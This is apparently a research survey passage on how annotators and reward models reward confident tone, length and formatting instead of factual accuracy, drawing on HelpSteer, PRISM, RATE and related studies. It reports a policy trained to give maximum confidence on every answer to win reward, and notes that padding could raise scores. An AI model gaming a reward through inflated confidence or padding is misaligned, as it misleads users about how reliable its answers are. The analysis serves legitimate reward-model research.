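An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests why crowdworkers might mark errors that are not there. Hosking and colleagues collected error marks and quality ratings for 900 outputs. As an attention check, they sometimes showed an answer with the wrong prompt, so a summary of one news story might appear under a request to summarise another.

Crowdworkers correctly marked down such an answer as irrelevant, rating it below the other answer on the screen more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so the swap should not have affected how many factual errors they marked. Yet they marked more factual errors in the swapped answers, and more self-contradictions. They did not mark more repetition or refusals.

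This looks like a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects ratings of specific attributes. An annotator who decides that an answer is bad is more likely to believe that its facts are wrong. But some annotators may have misunderstood the question. A product description that gives the weight of a different product is in a sense factually wrong about the one in the prompt.

If annotators' overall impression of an answer affects their factuality marks, a confident tone can raise those marks indirectly by improving that impression. Asking about each attribute separately would not prevent this. The instructions in this experiment already asked annotators to judge each criterion separately where possible, and gave the example that an irrelevant answer with correct information should pass on factuality. The same effect may explain some of the correlation between attribute labels in datasets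 such as HelpSteer.

There is still a good reason to ask about factuality separately. When Hosking and colleagues used the error marks to predict overall quality ratings, refusals had the largest weight and factual errors a much smaller one. Learning to detect factual errors would therefore do little to help a single-score reward model predict such ratings. It would help a factuality head more, but the labels for factuality are less reliable than those for other attributes. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind. Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to see.

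### Assertiveness and overall quality

Across the 1,500 answers, ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. Answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest quality ratings.

Good answers may strike readers as assertive, so this correlation does not show that people reward assertiveness. The third group was also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. A clear and complete answer is persuasive in any tone, so they may partly have been rating quality again.

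This correlation matters more for reward models that output a single score than for those with separate attribute heads. A preference for assertive answers could still affect ArmoRM's attribute heads, however, because their backbone was trained on preference data.

Hosking and colleagues also found what they call preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. For the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B Chat had higher assertiveness ratings than the other models. Meta trained it with reinforcement learning on human preferences, while Cohere fine-tuned its Command models on preference scores without reinforcement learning. The two companies used different base models and different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere.

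Llama 2 was not always assertive either. With no instruction about tone, it answered the question about sloe gin by warning that making it at home might be illegal. The more secure finding is that the largest Command model received lower assertiveness ratings than other models at the same quality, so people sometimes rate answers with a modest tone highly.

### Longer answers and perceived factuality

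In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied two other surface cues, length and formatting. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening prompt, and the participant gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants also rated their favourite of these answers on seven attributes, including how "factual and informative" it was.

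Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each text. For the overall ratings, they fitted a regression that can be written in simplified form as

$$\text{rating} = C + M + P + \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k z_k + \text{error}$$

where $z_k$ is the response's standardised value on feature $k$. The term $C$ absorbs everything that the responses in a conversation share, including the prompt and the person rating them. The terms $M$ and $P$ account for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. Each $w_k$ is therefore the difference in rating that goes with one more standard deviation of a feature, among answers to the same prompt.

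Length had the largest coefficient, at 5.56 points. The coefficient was 1.93 for lists and headings and −2.14 for refusals and disclaimers. Caution and caveat phrases made almost no difference (0.05, with a standard error of 0.16). This is evidence against a general dislike of cautious wording, but the researchers chose these phrases to represent safety, so they differ from hedges such as "I think it was Pasteur".

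The ratings of factuality exist only for the favourite answer. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether people rated their favourite as more factual when it differed more from the alternatives on some feature, compared with the same person's ratings in other conversations. In simplified form,

$$F_{ic} = a_i + \sum_k b_k \big(x^{\text{chosen}}_{ick} - \bar{x}^{\text{others}}_{ick}\big) + e_{ic}$$

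where $F_{ic}$ is perceived factuality, $a_i$ is the participant's usual level and $e_{ic}$ is the remaining error. The standardised coefficient was 0.09 for length. It was only 0.01 for informational density, which the researchers measured by counting numbers and capitalised words per 100 words. When they used the favourite's own length instead of its difference from the alternatives, the coefficient for length rose to 0.16, which was still the largest of the twelve.

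Participants rated longer answers as slightly more factual. A favourite that was one standard deviation longer, relative to its competitors, scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on factuality. This may not be bias. Participants rated "factual" and "informative" together, and a longer answer can easily be more informative. HelpSteer's correctness scale has a similar problem because it also rewards completeness. Nobody checked whether the responses were true, so the longer ones may also have been more accurate.

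People may have considered accuracy even though the coefficient for density was low, because density measures capitalised words and numbers, not truth. The false claim that Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin in 1880 has as many of both as the true claim that Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928. Participants also rated factuality only after the whole conversation, for an answer they had already chosen, so they may have been justifying their choice. An experiment that lengthened answers at random without adding information could separate these possibilities, which an analysis of existing ratings cannot do.

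Hosking and colleagues found a different pattern for length. Crowdworkers rated longer answers higher in quality until repetition became a problem, but they marked more factual errors in both short and long answers than in medium-length ones. At least in that dataset, making a long answer longer would not have made it seem more factual.

PRISM also provides some evidence on the halo effect. Chen and colleagues averaged participants' ratings of each model on each attribute. Across the 21 models, the averages for different attributes had a mean correlation of 0.92, so models that seemed more factual also tended to seem more helpful, more creative and so on. This could be a halo effect, or some models may be better on every attribute. The ratings still contained some information about specific attributes. People who said an attribute mattered a lot to them gave higher ratings to models that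 other participants had rated highly on that attribute, even after the researchers accounted for each model's general quality.

### A dataset without a length bias

Some human ratings show no preference for longer answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 4,000 individual ratings and 2,000 pairwise comparisons from crowdworkers, who judged answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Average length did not rise with the rating either. Answers rated 3 out of 7 averaged 49.7 words, and those rated 7 averaged 48.3. GPT-3.5, which judged the same kinds of answers, also showed no preference for length in comparisons, though the few answers it rated 2 were much shorter than the rest.

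Raters judged overall quality, with accuracy as one of several criteria, so their judgements do not show whether length affects factuality ratings. Bansal and colleagues also caution that people may still prefer longer responses in general. The short answers do not fully explain the difference from PRISM, because PRISM's median response was also short, at 57 words.

The use of a single model explains it better. In later turns of the PRISM conversations, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the coefficient for length fell from 5.56 points to 1.84. A preference that small would be hard to detect in 500 pairs of answers, especially with labels this noisy. The crowdworkers' ratings and comparisons implied the same preference for only 40.6% of pairs, and about 33% would have matched by chance, given how often they chose each option. The result rules out a strong length bias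 among short answers from Alpaca-7B, but not a weak one.

The mismatch between ratings and comparisons also matters for attribute heads, which usually learn from ratings. According to the paper's abstract, annotators rated denser answers higher but put accuracy first when they compared two answers. If so, ratings would be the worse source for a correctness head. But in an example the paper discusses, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while those who gave ratings penalised it for its density and for not following the instructions. Neither the abstract's claim nor this example is enough to decide which method gives more accurate labels.

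### What readers infer from a confident tone

Outside annotation work, people rely on answers much more when the wording is confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
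| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Most of the paper's percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase. The order of the phrases in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. An annotator who cannot verify a claim is in much the same position as these readers and may make the same inference when rating correctness. The two tasks differ, though, because a hedge is a good reason to look something up before relying on it, but it is not evidence of a mistake if the annotator can check the answer.

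Relying on confident wording is sensible when the wording reflects how likely the model is to be right. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain its verdicts and report its uncertainty. They then adjusted the reported uncertainty to reflect how often the model was right. They also had GPT-4o write a less assertive and a more assertive version of each explanation. In total, 467 people in the United States gave 1,868 ratings of how assertive the explanations were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

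People noticed the differences in tone, and their assertiveness ratings rose from the least to the most assertive version. But the correlation between these ratings and the model's certainty was only 0.145. This is partly because GPT-4o changed the tone of two of the three versions while the certainty stayed the same, which lowers the correlation. Among the explanations with their original tone, the correlation was 0.194, which is still weak and could be due to chance. A larger comparison without the rewrites used a model to score assertiveness and found a correlation of 0.3 with certainty.

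Tone was a poor guide to how certain GPT-4 was, though perhaps not a useless one. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that overly assertive explanations could mislead people, but their respondents rated only how assertive an explanation was, not whether it was true, and the researchers did not test how assertiveness affected anyone's beliefs. The measure of certainty may also be flawed. In one check, the researchers measured certainty as the predicted probability that a statement is true. If the correlations use the same scale, a firm and well-founded rejection of a false statement counts as low certainty, and the real link between tone and certainty may be stronger than these figures suggest.

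## Correlations between attribute labels

An annotator who rates an answer on five attributes may judge each one separately or may base all five ratings on one general impression. The HelpSteer datasets allow a partial check, because people rated every answer on all five attributes and NVIDIA published the correlations between the ratings. Attribute heads train directly on such ratings, so these correlations are more relevant to them than studies of overall quality are.

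| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
| Length in characters | 0.195 | 0.085 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings are almost interchangeable. The means and standard deviations that Wang and colleagues report imply that an answer's two ratings typically differ by less than half a point on a 0-to-4 scale.

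A halo effect could explain this. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked more factual errors when an answer appeared under the wrong prompt, and HelpSteer2's annotators may likewise have let their general opinion of an answer affect its correctness rating. But wrong answers really are unhelpful. Someone who asks who discovered penicillin gains nothing from being told Louis Pasteur, so a careful annotator should rate that answer low on both correctness and helpfulness.

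### Why the correlation rose

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness is more strongly correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer because nearly all HelpSteer2 answers are coherent (3.64 out of 4 on average, up from 3.30), so how helpful an answer is depends mainly on its factual accuracy. That is plausible, but some of the increase comes from a wider spread of ratings, which raises a correlation even if annotators behave as before. The standard deviation of both ratings rose from about 1.0 to 1.27. If the gaps between the two ratings had stayed as large as in HelpSteer, the correlation would still have reached 0.91. Some of the remaining increase probably comes from combining three annotators' ratings, where HelpSteer had one, because random errors partly cancel out.

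Annotators' errors on helpfulness and correctness also seem to go together. As a final step, NVIDIA dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Correctness ratings played no part in this filter, yet agreement on correctness rose by 0.078, almost as much as agreement on helpfulness (0.085). Agreement on verbosity rose by only 0.012. Annotators who disagreed about helpfulness evidently tended to disagree about correctness too.

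A rough calculation points the same way. If two annotators agree with each other at a level $\rho$, the average of three annotators' ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{3\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

which is 0.92 for HelpSteer2's agreement of 0.79 on each attribute. Two averages with unrelated errors could not correlate above 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. The reported figure is 0.943. The margin is small, and the formula treats weighted kappa as a measure of reliability, which is only approximately right. If NVIDIA computed the correlation from single ratings instead of averages, the limit would be 0.79 and the excess much larger.

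A halo effect would produce shared errors of this kind, but so would ordinary ignorance. An annotator who believes that Pasteur discovered penicillin will rate an answer that says so as both correct and helpful.

### A correctness scale that includes completeness

Correctness and helpfulness labels correlate partly because their definitions overlap. The HelpSteer guideline for correctness rules out mistakes and hallucinations, but it also includes the criterion "The response covers everything required in the instruction." An answer with no false information drops from 4 to 3 if it leaves out a small amount. An answer that is irrelevant or does not attempt the task gets a 0. Covering the request and staying on topic are also part of being helpful.

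The original HelpSteer guidelines by Wang and colleagues give annotators an example in which the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One response copies the passage's first sentence, which is true, and receives a 1 for correctness. A longer response that also mentions eye damage and LCD screens receives a 4. Neither misstates the passage, but the longer one scores higher because it covers more of what the user asked for.

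Factual accuracy depends only on the claims an answer makes, while completeness also depends on the claims it leaves out. "Alexander Fleming" is an accurate reply to "Who discovered penicillin, and when?", but it lacks the date. Adding "in 1928" should raise its correctness rating on NVIDIA's scale, but adding a heading should not.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines discourage rewarding length for its own sake. In one example, the user wants a yes or no answer. Both "No" and a full sentence saying the same thing get a 4 for correctness, but the sentence loses a point for helpfulness. Correctness and helpfulness also move together in the examples annotators saw. The two scores never differ by more than one point across the seven worked ratings NVIDIA published for the two datasets.

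Coherence provides better evidence of a halo effect, because a clearly written claim is no more likely to be true. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and adding the other three attributes raises this only to 73.0%. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.635 but adds almost nothing once correctness is known, which is possible only if coherence and correctness ratings correlate with each other at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Some of this correlation could be legitimate, since an answer that contradicts itself is less coherent and also contains at least one false claim.

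HelpSteer2's annotators also ticked separate boxes for incorrect information and for missing key information, but the HelpSteer2 reward models predict the five ratings, which mix the two kinds of fault. A head trained on the incorrect-information box would come closer to measuring factuality.

### Telling a halo from a real dependence

HelpSteer2's individual ratings would let researchers correlate one annotator's correctness rating with a different annotator's helpfulness rating of the same answer. If this correlation were well below the one between a single annotator's correctness and helpfulness ratings, the likely reason would be a halo effect or a factual mistake that affected both of that annotator's ratings. A real dependence between the attributes would still produce a correlation across annotators, but so would biases they all share, such as a liking for confident answers.

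The annotators' confidence marks are another way to test for a halo effect. The effect should be strongest where annotators could not verify the key information and had little else to judge by, so correctness and helpfulness ratings should correlate more closely for those answers. But those answers may also differ in other ways, so a closer correlation would at most suggest a halo effect.

The most informative data would combine gold labels with answers whose truth and usefulness vary separately. These could include true answers that ignore the question and false answers that look useful, both of which are easy to write. Fact-checkers would verify the claims, and annotators would rate the answers without seeing the verdicts. The halo effect would be how much higher annotators rate the correctness of the more appealing of two equally accurate and complete answers.

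*Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) is only indirectly relevant here because it compares ratings with other ratings. People and language-model agents rated statements for truthfulness and several other qualities. Accuracy and truthfulness ratings correlated at 0.71 for people and 0.92 for the agents. The agents may simply have treated accuracy and truthfulness as synonyms, which would be reasonable. A stronger halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every rating, should also have raised the agents' correlation between comprehensibility and truthfulness, but it was only 0.20, compared with 0.32 for people.

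Wang and colleagues have indirect evidence that the HelpSteer correctness labels contain information that the other labels lack. They trained a language model on answers tagged with attribute ratings, then requested answers with the highest ratings. They left each attribute out of training in turn and measured the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The score fell from 0.561 to 0.547 without correctness and rose to 0.575 without helpfulness, which they take as a sign that pursuing helpfulness can reduce accuracy somewhat. But the score fell further without coherence, complexity or verbosity, and furthest without verbosity (0.522), so it is hard to conclude that the correctness labels have any special connection to truth.

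### Truthfulness and honesty ratings from GPT-4

UltraFeedback's labels come from a model, so they could have a different kind of halo effect. Cui and colleagues defined truthfulness as staying grounded in the instruction and in real-world knowledge without self-contradiction. GPT-4 rated each attribute using a separate prompt that described every score from 1 to 5. For honesty, Cui and colleagues relied on two sources of questions with reference answers, because a reference makes it easier to judge whether an answer's doubt is appropriate. Many of the dataset's other prompts came from chat data without reference answers, so GPT-4 had to rely on its own knowledge.

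To validate GPT-4's judgement, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. The comparisons covered overall quality, so they do not validate the truthfulness ratings. The HelpSteer team criticised GPT-4 labels for this lack of human validation.

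UltraFeedback could also be used to test how hedging affects ratings. Before each model answered, Cui and colleagues gave it a randomly chosen principle. One principle, reprinted in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, told the model to use "weakeners" such as "I guess" and "probably" when unsure. Comparing truthfulness ratings across principles, within one source of prompts, would show whether GPT-4 rates answers written under this instruction differently. As in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the instruction may also change what the answers claim, so someone would have to fact-check a sample.

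Researchers still use these ratings as correctness labels. In one test, *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) counts an UltraFeedback answer as correct if GPT-4 gave it a 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. Under that rule, tone can legitimately change the label. "I think it might have been Alexander Fleming" is true, but GPT-4 could take a point off its honesty rating for needless doubt, and the answer would count as incorrect.

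### When a model scores several attributes at once

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, tested what happens when GPT-4 rates several attributes in one output. They used SummEval, a dataset in which experts rated 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. GPT-4 scored every summary from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Consistency means factual agreement with the article, so it is the closest of the four to a factuality score.

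GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores. Stureborg and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which an earlier number biases later judgements towards it. A language model generates each score with its earlier scores in context, so a low coherence score can cause a low consistency score.

These two numbers exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such little variation limits how strongly their ratings can correlate with anything. We also lack a matching correlation for GPT-4 scores produced in separate outputs, so some of the 0.979 may reflect a general impression that GPT-4 would have formed anyway. A test in which the researchers moved coherence to different positions gives better evidence of anchoring. GPT-3.5's coherence scores correlated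 with the experts' at 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came last. The effect is in the expected direction but modest.

UltraFeedback avoids this problem because GPT-4 rated each attribute in a separate prompt, without access to its other scores for the same answer. However, GPT-4 scored four answers in each output, so its rating of one answer could have influenced the next.

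Stureborg and colleagues found another problem that separate prompts would not prevent. When GPT-3.5 could read the article, its consistency scores had a correlation of 0.250 with the experts'. When they removed the article, so that it could no longer check the summary against it, the correlation was still 0.167. It must have used clues in the summary itself, such as fluent wording or plausible content. A factuality head trained on labels like these would learn those clues along with whatever checking the model had done.

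### Verbosity in ArmoRM's scores

Wang and colleagues report that most of ArmoRM's head outputs are "highly correlated with verbosity", though they give no figures. They considered this a bias, so they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's output from each of the others, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on UltraFeedback's answers. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness comes from different data and concerns different quantities, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

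ArmoRM's verbosity head was trained on the original HelpSteer, where verbosity had a correlation of 0.256 with helpfulness. UltraFeedback's answers also come from models as weak as Alpaca-7B and as strong as GPT-4, so if the stronger models wrote longer answers, length would correlate with actual quality in that dataset. ArmoRM was not trained on HelpSteer2, for which NVIDIA generated some answers with randomly chosen attribute settings. Those random settings would weaken any link between length and quality.

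The other difference is that ArmoRM's developers were looking at predictions, which usually correlate more strongly than the labels behind them. A label contains random error that a head cannot predict. If two heads fitted by linear regression on the same features each explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in their labels, and the unexplained parts are unrelated, then on the training data

$$\text{Corr}(\text{labels}) = R^2 \times \text{Corr}(\text{predictions})$$

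If $R^2$ were 0.4, HelpSteer's correlation of 0.256 between labels would correspond to a correlation of 0.64 between head outputs. A developer who looked only at the labels would underestimate how strongly the trained heads' outputs correlate.

The 0.06 correlation in HelpSteer2 is between verbosity and helpfulness, not verbosity and correctness. Given how closely correctness and helpfulness correlate, the correlation between verbosity and correctness could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.39.

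### What a correlation can establish

The correlation of 0.943 limits how much a separate correctness head can add. Helpfulness ratings account for 89% of the variance in correctness ratings, and some of the remaining 11% is noise. To test their 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 reward model on RewardBench, Wang and colleagues weighted its helpfulness output by 0.65 and its correctness output by 0.8. If the heads reproduce their labels well, this is close to putting a weight of 1.45 on a single quantity, and one head is unlikely to reveal the other's mistakes.

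The same figure could come from annotators who judged only truth and completeness or from annotators who recorded their general impression twice, so it doesn't show whether annotators reward a confident tone. Rewriting the Pasteur answer more assertively might raise both ratings if annotators were recording a general impression, but would change neither if they judged only truth and completeness.

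A low correlation can also hide a bias. Suppose annotators add a bonus for length, $L$, to the truth of an answer, $t$:

$$\text{rating} = t + 0.3L$$

Both quantities have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between $t$ and $L$ is −0.3 because longer answers are slightly less accurate. The covariance between rating and length is then $-0.3 + 0.3 = 0$, so someone analyzing the labels would find no preference for long answers. A head that fitted these ratings well would still learn the bonus for length, and a policy could raise its score by padding its answers without changing any claims.

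## What happens to the score when only the style is changed?

A correlation can miss a bonus for length, as in the example above, but an experiment can detect it. The experiment is to change one surface cue in an answer, keep every claim the same, and score both versions. Both are equally true, so a correctness head that works as intended should give them the same score. If bold text or a firm tone raises the score of the Pasteur answer, the increase is the head's bonus for that style.

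Averaged over many answers, the difference is what statisticians call an average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x, y^{(1)}) - r(x, y^{(0)}) \,\big]$$

Here $y^{(1)}$ is an answer with the cue and $y^{(0)}$ is the same answer without it.

An edit test should include wrong answers as well as right ones. A scoring head that added points for confidence only to right answers would still separate truth from error, but adding them to wrong answers makes the two harder to tell apart. The test should also compare the effect of style with the penalty for a false claim. A bonus of 0.1 for tone hardly matters if a false claim lowers the score by 2 points, but it can decide which answer scores higher if a false claim lowers it by only 0.02.

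*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that changes 15 attributes of an answer one at a time. The attributes include assertiveness and correctness, so their effects can be compared. For each attribute, GPT-4o first marks the relevant words, then rewrites the answer around them, making the higher-scoring answer of a pair worse or the lower-scoring one better. The researchers record whether the reward model's preference flips. If changes in assertiveness flipped it more often than changes in correctness, the reward model would be weighting the two wrongly.

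The experiments used three small single-score reward models from the OpenAssistant project. For a model with several heads, the method combines the outputs into one number before counting flips, so it would need some adapting to test a correctness head. Flips are also a blunt measure, because almost any edit can flip a near-tie.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

It is hard to change only the style of an answer. A language model asked to make an answer more confident may also correct its spelling, shorten it, or drop a caveat that was itself a factual claim. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) tests an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and shows that these unintended changes can produce badly misleading results.

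Researchers added typos to reviews that started with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so a researcher who compared the original with the rewrite would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

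RATE does this for every answer. If $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is the rewrite of $y$ that has the cue ($w=1$) or lacks it ($w=0$), then for an answer that starts out with the cue the estimate is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Both terms have been through the rewriter, so the incidental changes it tends to make affect both and cancel out. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, as did a plain comparison of reviews that do and don't start with a vowel, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

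The rewriter's side effects cancel only if they are the same in both directions of rewriting and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the cue. Edits to tone can easily break the first condition. Adding hedges lengthens a response and removing them shortens it, so the hedged version is longer in every comparison, and RATE would count the effect of the extra length as part of the effect of hedging. The word swaps in *Critical or Compliant?* avoid this problem because they keep length fixed.

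Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to leading reward models from RewardBench. The plain comparison had suggested a large preference for length, but most of it disappeared under RATE, probably because the longer answers in the evaluation data were also better in other ways. This casts some doubt on the correlation with verbosity that ArmoRM's developers found in most of the model's heads, because it came from the same kind of comparison. For positive sentiment, however, RATE gave larger effects than the plain comparison. The tests covered length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment, but not assertiveness.

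Adding a cue may also affect the score differently than removing it does. The effect of adding confidence to hedged answers is the one that matters for a policy that can raise its score by making those answers firmer.

### A confidence score at the end of an answer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence stated with an answer without rewriting the answer. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a random high score (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3) to each answer.

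They tested ArmoRM's combined score and the reward implied by Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The increase in an answer's likelihood after this training can serve as that answer's reward.

Both models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward when the number was high. This is defensible for the better answer in each pair, but they also did it for the worse one. In another test, when the better answer had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, both models picked the worse answer far more often than they had without the numbers.

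A confidence number differs somewhat from a confident tone, though. In "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. Confidence: 1", the low number contradicts the firm sentence, so a reward model might mark the answer down for being incoherent. Repeating the test with hedged sentences would help to show whether this happens, since a high number would then be the one that doesn't fit. The worse answer in a RewardBench pair is also not always false, so a high number is sometimes appropriate for it.

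### From the reward model to the policy

Leng and colleagues then trained policies using single-score reward models instead of ArmoRM. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The table gives this error for Llama-3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Lower is better.

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
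|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.861 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.884 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.895 |
| PPO-M (corrected reward model) | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.839 |
| PPO-C (corrected reward calculation) | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.803 |

The paper states that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in these results the calibration error fell on three of the four datasets. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the policy to state its confidence, the error was higher than with ordinary PPO on all four. That fits the result of Shapira and colleagues that optimisation needs some variation to work on, since a policy that never states its confidence during training cannot gain reward by inflating it.

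On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policy in the third row got 10.46% of the problems right, and its calibration error was 0.8954. These add up to 1, as they would if the policy gave every answer full confidence. The AUC also supports this reading. It is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and it was exactly 0.5, no better than chance. The same pattern appears on a set of counting problems. Training with a reward for high confidence numbers had apparently led the policy to give the highest number every time, at least on these two datasets.

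### Two ways to correct the reward for confidence

The first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues made four versions of each training pair by attaching a high score $h$ and a low score $l$ to the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

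The reward model was retrained to score high confidence above low confidence on the chosen answer, and low above high on the rejected one. This worked on the test pairs, where the retrained model scored low confidence higher on rejected answers. It ranked answers without confidence numbers about as well as before.

PPO-M avoids the cost of collecting gold labels, but it assumes the preferred answer is correct. If annotators preferred a confident but false answer, the loss trains the reward model to reward even higher confidence in that answer. The correction also targets the confidence number at the end of the response, so it may not change how the reward model scores wording such as "undoubtedly" or "I think".

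The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, scores the remaining text as $\hat r$, and compares the result with a running average of past rewards, $\bar r$. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy receives

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

which rearranges to $r - \bar r = 2s(\hat r - \bar r)$. Full confidence doubles the distance from the average, in either direction, and zero confidence removes it. If an answer scores 1 point below average, a policy that claimed to be 90% sure ends up 1.8 points below, while one that claimed to be 10% sure ends up only 0.2 below.

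The formula is linear in $s$, so the policy does best by claiming full confidence when its expected score is above average and no confidence when it is below average. It never gains by reporting 70% confidence, even when that is accurate. The running average also mixes scores from different prompts, although Bradley-Terry rewards are not comparable across prompts. A correctness head trained on absolute ratings would suit this method better than the single-score models it was tested with.

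Both corrections reduced calibration error on all four datasets in the table without much loss elsewhere. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the policies scored 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO. But the policies' stated confidence hardly got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the AUC was 0.557 with PPO-M and 0.584 with PPO-C, compared with 0.582 for ordinary PPO. Most of the improvement in calibration there seems to come from lower stated confidence overall. On GSM8K, the PPO-M policy was right 12% of the time with a calibration error of 0.84, which suggests an average stated confidence of about 96%.

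### Bold text, lists and links

Formatting is easier than tone to edit without changing anything else, because removing bold from a phrase leaves every word in place. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained a given cue, removed the cue, and had several preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each cue. The table shows how often the version with the cue won, counting ties as half a win.

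| Model | Kind of score | Bold | List | Emoji | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Combined score from many heads | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | Single score | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | Single score | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | Written judgement | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Written judgement | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% | 88.75% |

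With 200 pairs, any result between about 43% and 57% is compatible with no preference. ArmoRM shows no clear preference for or against lists or emojis, tends to score links and an affirmative tone lower, and scores the bold version higher in almost every pair. The bold result is the clearest evidence here that a surface cue alone can change the score of a reward model built from separate attributes.

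However, a win rate measures how often the bold version scored higher, not by how much. ArmoRM could reach 98% with a tiny bonus on every pair, so its win rate is not evidence of a large effect. In best-of-n, a tiny bonus would matter only when the competing answers were almost equally good.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM is less sensitive to format because it scores several attributes that have little to do with formatting. They offer a similar explanation for UltraFeedback, which also uses attribute ratings. Its preferred answers were 13% longer than its rejected ones, compared with 36% in data from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 made an overall judgement. This is only weak support for the explanation, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

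Removing one bias from a single-score model can evidently strengthen another. The developers of OffsetBias-RM retrained FsfairX to remove several biases. The model's preference for bold fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Reber and colleagues studied the same pair of models with RATE and found that the retraining had reduced the length bias less than it first appeared, and that it may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

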